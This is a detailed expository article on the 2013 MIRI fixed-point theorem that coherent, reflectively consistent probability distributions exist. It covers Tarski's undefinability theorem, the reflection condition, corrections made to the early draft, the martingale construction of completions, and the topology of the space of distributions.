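# The fixed-point proof that reflectively consistent probability distributions exist

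## The theorem and what it asks of a probability distribution

Probabilistic logic assigns each sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a formal language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, and that some probability distribution over its sentences is then right about its own values to any finite precision. The corresponding claim about truth is false, as logicians have known since the 1930s. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that such a distribution exists, but it does not construct one.

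### Sentences, theories and completions

A first-order language is a set of symbols with rules for combining them. Some symbols are logical (and, or, not, if, equals, for every, there exists). The rest name particular objects, functions and relations, such as 0, + and < in the language of arithmetic. A sentence is a complete statement in these symbols, such as "for every x there is a y with x < y". The languages here are countable, so each language's sentences can be written in a single infinite list.

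A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from them. Examples of theories include Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, from which nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows. From here on L is a countable first-order language and T is a consistent theory in L. A computer program must be able to list T's axioms, and T must be strong enough to handle the rational numbers and the coding of sentences described below. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for this.

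A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for every symbol, in which all the axioms are true. Every sentence is either true or false in a given model. If a sentence is true in one model of the theory and false in another, it is undecided, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every T of the kind just described leaves some sentences undecided.

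The set of all sentences true in a given model of T is a completion of T, meaning a consistent set of sentences that extends T and contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Conversely, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every completion is the set of sentences true in some model. A completion is therefore one way to settle every question that T leaves open.

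Code numbers let us use a language about numbers to make statements about its own sentences. We can give each sentence its own number, for example by replacing every symbol with a fixed block of digits and reading the result as one long number. 'φ', with quotation marks, stands for the code number of the sentence φ. A property of sentences, such as following from T, then becomes a property of numbers, which a formula of L can express.

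With codes in hand, logicians can prove the diagonal lemma. For every formula ψ(x) with one open place x, there is a sentence G such that the equivalence

G ⇔ ψ('G')

follows from T. So G is equivalent to a claim about its own code number, and it makes no difference which property ψ expresses.

Because of the diagonal lemma, L cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose L had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences, so that True('φ') ⇔ φ for every sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)" gives a sentence G with G ⇔ ¬True('G'). But True('G') ⇔ G as well, so G ⇔ ¬G, a contradiction. This result is Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936, and its proof formalizes the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

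### Where the theorem came from

The attempt to get around Tarski's theorem with probabilities began at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI (2013) gave the dates as 11 to 18 November 2012 and listed four participants: Christiano from UC Berkeley, Yudkowsky from MIRI, and Herreshoff and Bárász from Google. Christiano had the idea of using a fixed-point theorem. Yudkowsky presented the result in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where he recalled that the group spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that worked.

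MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced the write-up on 22 March 2013 and reprinted part of its introduction, where the four authors review the standard responses to Tarski. One is to discuss the truth of sentences of L only in a richer meta-language. Another is to accept that some sentences, including the liar, are neither true nor false. They found the second response unsatisfying because such languages have no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined, and because much harmless self-reference becomes undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed to keep every sentence and let some have intermediate probabilities. They argued that this gives up very little, since people already have to treat most meaningful assertions as uncertain.

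MIRI wanted the result for systems that reason about their own reasoning. By a theorem of Martin Löb, no consistent theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove that everything provable in it is true. It can prove this only of weaker theories. If a program replaced itself with a new version only after proving that the new version's mathematics was sound, each version would therefore have to use weaker mathematics than the one before. Yudkowsky hoped that a system might be able to trust itself by using a probability function instead of a truth predicate. He said the theorem had not settled the matter, because nobody had yet produced a computable version or analyzed an agent that uses one.

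Christiano lectured on the work at Harvard on 15 October 2013, and *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, MIRI's notice accompanying the lecture video, credits him with the approach. The write-up, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", stayed a draft for years, and Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) still lists it as unpublished.

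### The function ℙ and the symbol P

Two different things go by the name of probability in this theorem, and several of the first readers tripped over the difference.

ℙ is a function that takes a sentence and returns a real number. It belongs to the ordinary mathematics in which people state and prove the theorem, outside the formal language. P is a symbol added to L to form a larger language L′, which has new sentences such as 0.2 < P('φ') < 0.4. In each model, P denotes a function on code numbers, which can differ from one model to another. T has no axioms about P, so P('φ') could be 0.3 in one model of T and 12 in another.

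The theorem concerns coherent distributions. A distribution ℙ is coherent if there is some way of drawing a completion of T at random such that, for every sentence φ of L′, ℙ(φ) is the probability that the completion contains φ. A completion now has to decide every sentence of L′. It follows that consequences of T get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and ℙ(¬φ) is always 1 − ℙ(φ).

Coherence rules out some simple ways of assigning probabilities. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed giving 1 to every provable statement, 0 to every refutable one and 0.5 to the rest. Another replied with three statements that standard set theory neither proves nor refutes: the axiom of choice fails; it holds and the continuum hypothesis fails; both hold. No two of these can be true together, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1, and a coherent distribution can't give each of them 0.5.

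Coherence does not connect ℙ with P. A coherent distribution can have ℙ(φ) = 0.3 and still give probability 0 to the sentence 0.2 < P('φ') < 0.4. This only means that P denotes something other than ℙ in a set of completions with total probability 1. The theorem is about adding a connection between ℙ and P.

A logician can avoid self-reference by treating "the probability that" as an operator, a word that attaches to sentences the way "not" does. This requires no code numbers and produces no liar sentences. An operator can express the probability of a probability, as in an example Campbell-Moore borrows from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, where a weather forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance that by the evening the chance will have become 80%. But Campbell-Moore points out that an operator can't express "every tautology has probability 1" or "Chris has some degree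 of belief strictly between 0 and 1", because both quantify over sentences. A symbol that applies to code numbers can express them, but it also allows self-reference, through the diagonal lemma.

### Exact self-knowledge fails

The obvious thing to ask for is that ℙ be exactly right about itself. Whenever ℙ(φ) is smaller than, equal to or greater than a rational number r, ℙ should give probability 1 to the matching sentence: P('φ') < r, P('φ') = r or P('φ') > r. No coherent distribution can do this. Use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence G with

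G ⇔ P('G') < 1.

The equivalence follows from T, so both sides have the same probability under ℙ. Two cases cover everything, because no probability exceeds 1.

Suppose ℙ(G) < 1. Exactness gives ℙ(P('G') < 1) = 1. G is equivalent to P('G') < 1, so ℙ(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose ℙ(G) = 1. Exactness gives ℙ(P('G') = 1) = 1. But P('G') = 1 implies that G is false, so ℙ(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

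The clash is between introspection and the axioms of probability, and a good part of Campbell-Moore's thesis deals with it. The first case needs introspection only for a strict inequality, while the second needs it for an equation. Restricting introspection to strict inequalities therefore removes the second contradiction and allows ℙ(G) = 1. Christiano and his co-authors took this approach.

### The reflection condition and the theorem

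Their requirement, the reflection condition, uses open intervals with rational endpoints. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rationals a and b:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Let L be a countable first-order language, and let T be a consistent, computably listed theory in L that can code its own sentences and the rational numbers. Let L′ be L together with the symbol P. By the theorem, some coherent distribution ℙ over the sentences of L′ satisfies the reflection condition for every sentence of L′. We call such an ℙ a reflective distribution.

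Suppose ℙ(φ) = 0.7. The condition then requires probability 1 for 0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71, for 0.69999 < P('φ') < 0.70001, and for every narrower interval of this sort, but never for P('φ') = 0.7 itself. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a coauthor of the draft was content with that and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers. The endpoints a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the condition also covers sentences with probability exactly 0 or 1. If ℙ(φ) = 1, for example, the interval from 0.99 to 1.01 applies.

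The first case of the old argument still applies to the sentence G, where G ⇔ P('G') < 1, because it uses only the interval from −1 to 1. It shows that ℙ(G) = 1. By the equivalence, a reflective distribution also gives probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is below 1. It gives probability 1 to P('G') > 0.999 as well, and to the same statement with any number of further nines. The error is smaller than every positive rational number, and the distribution is right about every sentence that compares P('G') with a rational other than 1.

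Readers asked whether closed intervals, with ≤ in place of <, might work better. Yudkowsky answered that the group had tried them a fair amount without success. The same G rules out the most direct version. If ℙ(G) = 1, then 1 ≤ ℙ(G) ≤ 2, so a closed-interval condition would give probability 1 to 1 ≤ P('G') ≤ 2, which makes G false. If ℙ(G) < 1, pick a rational b with ℙ(G) ≤ b < 1. The condition would give probability 1 to P('G') ≤ b, which makes G true. Both cases end in contradiction, as before.

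The reflection condition is a statement about ℙ made from outside the formal language, which is why the post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* calls it "outer" reflection. Adding such a condition to a system as an axiom about the language's own probability symbol can make the system inconsistent. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb set up a basic axiom system in which every provable sentence has probability 1. They show that the system becomes inconsistent with the added axiom "if the probability of x is below 1, then it has probability 1 that the probability of x is below 1". Every reflective distribution satisfies the same principle read from outside, with ℙ in the outer positions, because it is then the reflection condition for the interval from −1 to 1.

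### Why a one-way condition is enough

One early reader thought the condition too weak because the implication runs in only one direction. It requires correct interval statements to get probability 1, but nothing seemed to stop incorrect ones from getting it too. The reader noted that existing theories of truth that keep only half of Tarski's equivalence tend to count too many sentences as true. One might even satisfy the condition trivially, by giving probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b.

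Coherence rules that out. The sentences 0 < P('φ') < 0.3 and 0.5 < P('φ') < 1 contradict each other, so no completion contains both, and they cannot both have probability 1. The same thought, carried through, gives a condition in the other direction:

if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To prove it, suppose first that ℙ(φ) is above b. Then b < ℙ(φ) < 2, so by reflection b < P('φ') < 2 has probability 1. Therefore P('φ') ≤ b has probability 0, and so does a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, which contradicts the assumption. If ℙ(φ) is below a, the same argument works with the interval from −1 to a.

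This is much stronger than the complaint suggests, because a closed-interval statement with any positive probability must be true. A person can think it 5% likely that they have badly misjudged their own confidence in something, but a reflective distribution assigns probability 0 to the hypothesis that P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at least ε, for any fixed ε > 0. When a = b, this means that if the sentence P('φ') = 0.7 has any positive probability, then ℙ(φ) is 0.7.

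A small mismatch remains between < in one direction and ≤ in the other, and no cleverer argument will remove it. The G of the last section has ℙ(0 < P('G') < 1) = 1 although ℙ(G) = 1, so the certainty of a strict inequality implies only that the non-strict one is true. The author who answered the complaint conceded that a reflective distribution gives probability 1 to slightly more strict inequalities than are true, and to slightly fewer non-strict ones. He thought that this was what makes the construction work.

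### A sentence about its own improbability

Yudkowsky's example was the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which he called the Whitely sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies a formal version:

G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3.

Every reflective distribution has ℙ(G) = 0.3, because any other value leads to a contradiction. If ℙ(G) < 0.3, reflection gives probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3, which is G, so ℙ(G) = 1. If ℙ(G) > 0.3, reflection gives probability 1 to P('G') > 0.3, which implies not-G, so ℙ(G) = 0.

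The argument doesn't work at 0.3 itself, because every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides. Reflection gives probability 1 to 0.2999 < P('G') < 0.3001 but doesn't determine on which side of 0.3 the value falls. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, that inequality has probability 0.3, and P('G') ≥ 0.3 has the remaining 0.7. Yudkowsky describes this as about a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over.

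Any rational threshold above 0 and up to 1 works the same way, and the probability must equal that threshold. Campbell-Moore adapts a story from Hilary Greaves in which the threshold is 0.5. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at acting. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 0.5. If her beliefs form a reflective distribution and she is sure of her boss's habits, her degree of belief must be 0.5.

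### A missing prime in the first draft

The first version of the draft contained a slip in the main theorem, which readers found within days. The theorem stated the reflection condition only for sentences φ of L, the language without P. With this restriction the theorem is true but nearly trivial, as one commenter noticed, because a distribution whose only values are 0 and 1 can satisfy the condition.

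The construction starts with a single model of T. Let P('φ') be 1 if φ is a sentence of L that is true in the model, and 0 otherwise. Let ℙ put all its weight on the completion that describes the model enlarged with P. Then ℙ(φ) and P('φ') agree exactly for every φ in L, with no need for open intervals. But P is now a plain truth predicate for L inside the larger language L′, which is the old remedy of using a meta-language. The commenter suspected that a meta-language had been brought in "sneakily".

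The condition has to range over all of L′ so that it covers sentences containing P, including liar sentences. A distribution that assigns only 0 and 1 then cannot satisfy it. Take G ⇔ P('G') < 0.5. If ℙ(G) = 0, reflection forces ℙ(G) = 1, and if ℙ(G) = 1, reflection forces ℙ(G) = 0. The proof in the draft already established the stronger statement, for all of L′, but the theorem omitted the prime on the L. A correction restored it.

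The same commenter also complained that the theorem supplies no formula of L that defines ℙ, and the correction does not address this. The language has a symbol for ℙ and any number of correct estimates of its values, but no definition of it.

### Leitgeb's earlier result

Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, used probabilities to address the liar paradox before Christiano and his co-authors did. He kept the truth predicate but weakened the condition on it. Tarski's equivalence requires True('φ') and φ to have the same truth value, while Leitgeb requires only that a rational person have the same degree of belief in both. He proved that this is consistent even for a language that contains its own truth predicate, provided that degrees of belief need only be finitely additive. This means that probabilities must add up across any finite number of mutually exclusive sentences,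 but not necessarily across infinitely many.

The liar sentence λ satisfies λ ⇔ ¬True('λ'), so the degree of belief in λ is 1 minus the degree of belief in True('λ'). The two degrees of belief are also equal, so both are one half.

Leitgeb's route to consistency also differed. According to its abstract, *On the Probabilistic Convention T* can be read as a quantitative version of the revision theory of truth. In the revision theory, one starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses it to evaluate every sentence, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats the process. The liar sentence changes truth value at each step. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, a later paper by Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, develops the approach with probabilities that track how often a sentence comes out true along such a sequence, continued past all the finite stages. That work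 uses the probability function to give a consistent account of a truth predicate. The language need not contain a symbol for the function, whereas the 2013 theorem requires only that the function be right about such a symbol.

### The proof in outline

The first step is to show that the space of all coherent distributions over L′ is non-empty, convex and compact. The second is to map each distribution ℙ to the set of coherent distributions that give probability 1 to every sentence a < P('φ') < b for which a < ℙ(φ) < b is true. These are the distributions that describe ℙ correctly. The third is to show that each of these sets is non-empty and convex, and that the map has a closed graph, a form of continuity for set-valued maps. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a distribution that belongs to the set it is mapped to. This distribution describes itself correctly, so it is reflective.

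## Coherent distributions over sentences

Defining coherence by a random draw of completions is natural, but the definition is awkward to apply, because to show that a given ℙ is coherent we would have to find a suitable way to draw them. The existence proof needs a test that depends only on the values of ℙ. A few simple rules about those values are enough, although the 2013 draft omits one.

### Measures on completions

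For a sentence φ of L′, let [φ] be the set of all completions of T that contain φ. A probability measure μ on completions gives a probability to each set [φ], and to every set that we can build from these by taking complements and countable unions. The set of all completions gets probability 1. When the sets in a finite or countably infinite family do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. ℙ is coherent if some such μ satisfies

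ℙ(φ) = μ([φ])

for every sentence φ of L′.

The simplest coherent distributions put all the weight on a single completion C, so that ℙ(φ) is 1 if C contains φ and 0 otherwise. If μ puts weight 0.7 on C and 0.3 on another completion D, every sentence has probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0, depending on which of the two contain it.

The draft defined coherence with a measure on models instead of completions, and some readers objected that there are too many models for this. T has an infinite model, so it also has models of every larger infinite size. Its models therefore form a proper class, a collection too large to be a set, whereas measure theory deals with subsets of a fixed set. When a reader asked about this, Christiano answered that he had meant some set of models with a probability measure on it.

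Completions avoid this problem because each one amounts to a sequence of yes-or-no answers to a countable list of sentences, so there are no more completions than real numbers. Using completions instead of models also loses nothing, because all that matters about a model here is which sentences are true in it. We can turn a measure on a set of models into a measure on completions by replacing each model with the completion that describes it, and we can convert back by picking one model for each completion.

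### Rules for the values of ℙ

Every coherent distribution obeys four rules:

- Every value ℙ(φ) lies between 0 and 1.
- Logical truths and the axioms of T have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ (the splitting rule).
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability (the equivalence rule).

The splitting rule holds because every completion that contains φ also contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ, so [φ] is the union of two disjoint sets. The equivalence rule holds because equivalent sentences belong to the same completions.

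The requirement that values lie between 0 and 1 doesn't follow from the other rules. Take two completions C and D, and give each sentence twice its value under the distribution concentrated on C, minus its value under the one concentrated on D. Logical truths get 2 − 1 = 1, contradictions get 0, and the splitting and equivalence rules still hold. But a sentence in C and not in D gets 2, and its negation gets −1.

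Three consequences will be useful. Splitting a logical truth by φ gives ℙ(φ) + ℙ(¬φ) = 1. The splitting rule also gives ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) ≤ ℙ(φ), because the other term cannot be negative. Finally, if T refutes a sentence A, then ℙ(A) = 0. Let τ be an axiom of T. Since ℙ(A ∧ ¬τ) ≤ ℙ(¬τ) = 0, the splitting rule gives ℙ(A) = ℙ(A ∧ τ). We can therefore join axioms to A one at a time without changing the probability. A refutation uses only finitely many axioms, and joining them all to A gives a contradiction, which has probability 0.

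It follows that sentences have the same probability whenever T proves them equivalent, even if logic alone does not. If T proves φ ⇔ ψ, then it refutes both φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ, so ℙ(φ) and ℙ(ψ) both equal ℙ(φ ∧ ψ). The arguments about G in the previous section relied on this, since G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3 is a theorem of T but not a logical truth.

### Building a completion one sentence at a time

The rules are also sufficient: any ℙ that obeys all four is coherent. Christiano and his co-authors proved this with a random construction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of all the sentences of L′. We go through the list and, at each step, keep either the sentence or its negation. Let Aₙ be the conjunction of the first n sentences kept, and let A₀ be some logical truth to start from. At the next step we keep φₙ₊₁ with its conditional probability

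ℙ(φₙ₊₁ | Aₙ) = ℙ(Aₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁) / ℙ(Aₙ),

and otherwise we keep ¬φₙ₊₁. By the splitting rule, the chance of keeping ¬φₙ₊₁ is ℙ(Aₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁) / ℙ(Aₙ). We never take an option whose chance is 0, so ℙ(Aₙ) is always positive and the division always makes sense.

Let C be the set of kept sentences. For each sentence of L′, C contains either that sentence or its negation. C is also consistent with T. A contradiction would involve only finitely many of the kept sentences, so T would refute some Aₙ, and Aₙ would have probability 0. C therefore contains every axiom of T, because otherwise it would contain the negation of one. So C is a completion of T.

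It remains to show that C contains a given sentence φ with probability ℙ(φ). We follow the conditional probability ℙ(φ | Aₙ) as n grows. It starts at ℙ(φ), because A₀ is a logical truth. Its expected value after the next step is an average over the two options:

ℙ(φₙ₊₁ | Aₙ) · ℙ(φ | Aₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁) + ℙ(¬φₙ₊₁ | Aₙ) · ℙ(φ | Aₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁)

= [ℙ(Aₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁ ∧ φ) + ℙ(Aₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁ ∧ φ)] / ℙ(Aₙ)

= ℙ(Aₙ ∧ φ) / ℙ(Aₙ) = ℙ(φ | Aₙ).

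(If one option has chance 0, we drop its term without changing the sum.) A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The expected value of a martingale never changes, so the expected value of ℙ(φ | Aₙ) is ℙ(φ) for every n.

Let k be φ's position on the list. From step k on, ℙ(φ | Aₙ) is 1 if we kept φ and 0 if we kept ¬φ. Because this value is always 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability that we kept φ. So the probability that C contains φ is ℙ(φ), as required. We don't need a martingale convergence theorem, because the construction settles each sentence after finitely many steps.

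The construction takes infinitely many steps, but no probability is lost in the limit. The finite steps guarantee that probabilities add up when we divide a set [φ] into finitely many sets of the same kind. A measure must also add up over infinite divisions, but [φ] cannot be divided into infinitely many non-empty sets of this kind. Suppose that non-empty sets [ψ₁], [ψ₂], … did divide up [φ] without overlapping. For every n, some completion would then contain φ and none of ψ₁, …, ψₙ. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences is consistent if all its finite subsets are. Some completion would therefore contain φ and none of the ψ's, so the sets [ψ₁], [ψ₂], … would not cover [φ].

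Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, then extends the probabilities of the sets [φ] to a unique measure on completions. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, also combined compactness with Carathéodory's theorem to show that a probability function on sentences determines a unique measure on models.

### An example with two sentences

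Let A be the sentence P('0 = 0') > 0.5 and let B be P('0 = 1') > 0.5. T has no axioms about P, so A and B can each be true or false whatever the other is. Suppose ℙ gives the four combinations these probabilities:

| | B | ¬B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ¬A | 0.1 | 0.4 |

By the splitting rule, ℙ(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and ℙ(B) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Suppose A and B come first on the list. We keep A with probability 0.5 and otherwise keep ¬A. If we kept A, we keep B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If we kept ¬A, we keep B with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The conditional probability of B thus starts at 0.4, moves to 0.6 or 0.2 with equal chances, and then goes to 1 or 0. B ends up in the completion with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is its starting value.

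The order of the list doesn't affect the result. If B comes first, we keep it with probability 0.4 and then keep A with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Both end up in the completion with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as the table requires.

This distribution is coherent but far from reflective. Since 0 = 0 is a logical truth and T refutes 0 = 1, a reflective distribution must give A probability 1 and B probability 0.

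### The rule missing from the draft

The draft listed the splitting rule, probability 1 for logical truths and probability 0 for contradictions, but not the equivalence rule. Readers who tried to derive that rule could not even show that φ ∧ ψ and ψ ∧ φ have the same probability. The splitting rule attaches the new sentence on the right, so it relates φ to longer sentences that begin with φ, never to a sentence that begins with ψ.

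They could not have succeeded, as a counterexample shows. Define the leftmost conjunct of a sentence as follows. If the sentence has the form α ∧ β, pass to α, and repeat until you reach a sentence that is not a conjunction. The leftmost conjunct of (A ∧ B) ∧ ¬A, for example, is A. Now choose a coherent distribution ℙ_λ for every sentence λ that is not a conjunction. The choices can be completely unrelated. Then let

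Q(φ) = ℙ_λ(φ), where λ is the leftmost conjunct of φ.

Q gives logical truths and the axioms of T probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, because every ℙ_λ does. Q also satisfies the splitting rule. The sentences φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ have the same leftmost conjunct, so Q takes all three probabilities from the same coherent distribution, which satisfies the rule.

But Q is not coherent. Let ℙ_A be the distribution in the table, and let ℙ_B be one that gives A and B together probability 0.9. Then Q(A ∧ B) = 0.3, while Q(B ∧ A) = 0.9. Q can also give a sentence and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. The leftmost conjunct of ¬A is ¬A itself, so we can choose a distribution for it in which ¬A has probability 0.8. Then Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(¬A) = 0.8, which add up to 1.3.

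The random construction relied on the missing rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. In the martingale calculation, we added the probabilities of Aₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁ ∧ φ and Aₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁ ∧ φ to get that of Aₙ ∧ φ. The splitting rule applies only when the new sentence, φₙ₊₁, is at the end of the conjunction, so we first have to use the missing rule to move φ to the left of φₙ₊₁.

Adding the equivalence rule to the list fixes this and makes the separate rule for contradictions unnecessary. If χ is a contradiction, χ ∧ χ and χ ∧ ¬χ are both equivalent to χ, so the splitting rule gives ℙ(χ) = 2ℙ(χ), and hence ℙ(χ) = 0. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, lists the axioms in this form: probability 1 for logical truths, equal values for equivalent sentences, and the splitting rule.

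Readers also found a smaller repair, which only swaps the order of one conjunction:

ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(¬ψ ∧ φ).

The equivalence rule follows from this version. Let φ and χ be logically equivalent. Splitting χ by ¬φ gives ℙ(χ) = ℙ(χ ∧ ¬φ) + ℙ(¬¬φ ∧ χ). The first term is 0 because χ ∧ ¬φ is a contradiction. Splitting ¬¬φ by χ gives ℙ(¬¬φ) = ℙ(¬¬φ ∧ χ) + ℙ(¬χ ∧ ¬¬φ), and the last term is 0 for the same reason. So ℙ(χ) = ℙ(¬¬φ). The same calculation with φ in place of χ gives ℙ(φ) = ℙ(¬¬φ), and therefore ℙ(φ) = ℙ(χ).

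If we state additivity with "or", equivalent sentences must have the same probability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) require non-negative values, probability 1 for logical truths, and ℙ(φ ∨ ψ) = ℙ(φ) + ℙ(ψ) whenever φ and ψ logically exclude each other. If φ and χ are equivalent, then φ excludes ¬χ and φ ∨ ¬χ is a logical truth, so ℙ(φ) + ℙ(¬χ) = 1. The same argument gives ℙ(χ) + ℙ(¬χ) = 1, so ℙ(φ) = ℙ(χ).

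The main theorem still holds after the correction, because its definition of coherence refers to a measure and not to the list of rules. A proof that used the uncorrected list to define the space of distributions would have had a gap, because that space contains functions like Q, and a fixed point in it might not be coherent.

### Gaifman, and Scott and Krauss

Logicians had studied probabilities on sentences for decades before 2013. According to Gaifman and Snir, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a program to define them for formal languages, but he used only a fragment with names, finitely many one-place predicates and no quantifiers. Haim Gaifman took the step to full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities in work that includes *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964). Yuan believes the equivalence between the rules and a measure on models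 is also due to Gaifman.

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in 1966, using a logic that allows infinitely long sentences. In *Can logic be combined with probability?*, Howson (2009) credits all three with a model theory for probability that defines consistency and consequence analogously to ordinary logic.

Gaifman's definition also included a requirement that Scott and Krauss named after him. In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "there is a number x with property F" to be the limit of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions F(0) ∨ F(1) ∨ … ∨ F(n) as n increases. Completions in which some number has property F but none of 0, 1, 2, … does therefore have total probability 0.

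Coherence doesn't imply Gaifman's condition. Let F(x) be the statement that x is the code number of a proof of a contradiction from T. Since T is consistent, F is false of every number, and T can prove this for each number separately by checking it. Every finite disjunction of the sentences F(0), F(1), ... therefore has probability 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency, so some completion of T contains "there is an x with F(x)". The distribution concentrated on that completion is coherent, but it gives this sentence probability 1, whereas Gaifman's condition requires 0.

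In Gaifman and Snir's framework, every sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Only "empirical" sentences, such as whether the 13th toss of a coin lands heads, can have probabilities in between. They point out that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function on all sentences, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. A coherent distribution in the 2013 sense can give a mathematical sentence a probability between 0 and 1, but only if T leaves the sentence undecided. Yuan's example of this limitation is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody can compute it, so a sensible person gives each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. But Peano arithmetic proves which digit is correct, so a coherent distribution over its completions gives that digit probability 1.

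Gaifman and Snir regard it as a kind of dogmatism to give probability 0 to a consistent sentence, since no later evidence can raise that value. We can build a coherent distribution that avoids this entirely by listing the sentences consistent with T, choosing for the nth one a completion of T that contains it, and giving that completion weight 1/(n(n + 1)). The weights ½, 1/6, 1/12, … sum to 1, so the distribution is coherent and every sentence consistent with T has positive probability. A reflective distribution cannot avoid dogmatism, because the sentence P('0 = 0') < 0.5 is consistent with T but reflection requires it to have probability 0.

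## The space of coherent distributions and its topology

Fixed-point theorems are about the points of a space, so the proof has to treat each distribution as a point. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … again be a list of all the sentences of L′. We can treat a distribution ℙ as the infinite sequence ℙ(φ₁), ℙ(φ₂), ℙ(φ₃), … and read its terms as coordinates between 0 and 1. If there were only two sentences, every assignment of values would be a point of a square, and with three it would be a point of a cube. Since L′ has infinitely many sentences, the assignments form a cube with infinitely many dimensions, written [0,1]^L′. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent points, which excludes most of the cube.

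### Convergence and distance

A sequence of distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … converges to ℙ if ℙₖ(φ) approaches ℙ(φ) for every sentence φ. Convergence may be much slower for some sentences than for others. For example, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day as it receives more proofs. The probabilities are not coherent on any day, because there are always theorems to which the algorithm has not yet assigned probability 1, but they converge for each sentence, and the limit is coherent.

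The topology that corresponds to this kind of convergence is the product topology. *An invitation to extension domination* (2022) describes its basic open sets for a closely related space. Each is the set of points that satisfy finitely many conditions of the form r < ℙ(φ) < s. The reflection condition uses open intervals of the same kind, so the interval statements that are true of ℙ determine which basic open sets contain it.

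Because L′ is countable, we can also measure closeness with a single number:

d(ℙ, ℚ) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ |ℙ(φₙ) − ℚ(φₙ)|, summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … add up to 1, so no distance exceeds 1.

For example, take the distribution ℙ from the table in the previous section, where A is P('0 = 0') > 0.5 and B is P('0 = 1') > 0.5. Let ℚ be any reflective distribution, so ℚ(A) = 1 and ℚ(B) = 0. Suppose the list of sentences begins with the six in this table.

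| n | φₙ | ℙ(φₙ) | ℚ(φₙ) | 2⁻ⁿ × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | A ∧ B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | A ∧ ¬B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | ¬A ∧ B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 6 | ¬A ∧ ¬B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0063 |

These terms add up to about 0.447. The remaining sentences together can add at most 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, so the distance is between 0.447 and 0.463.

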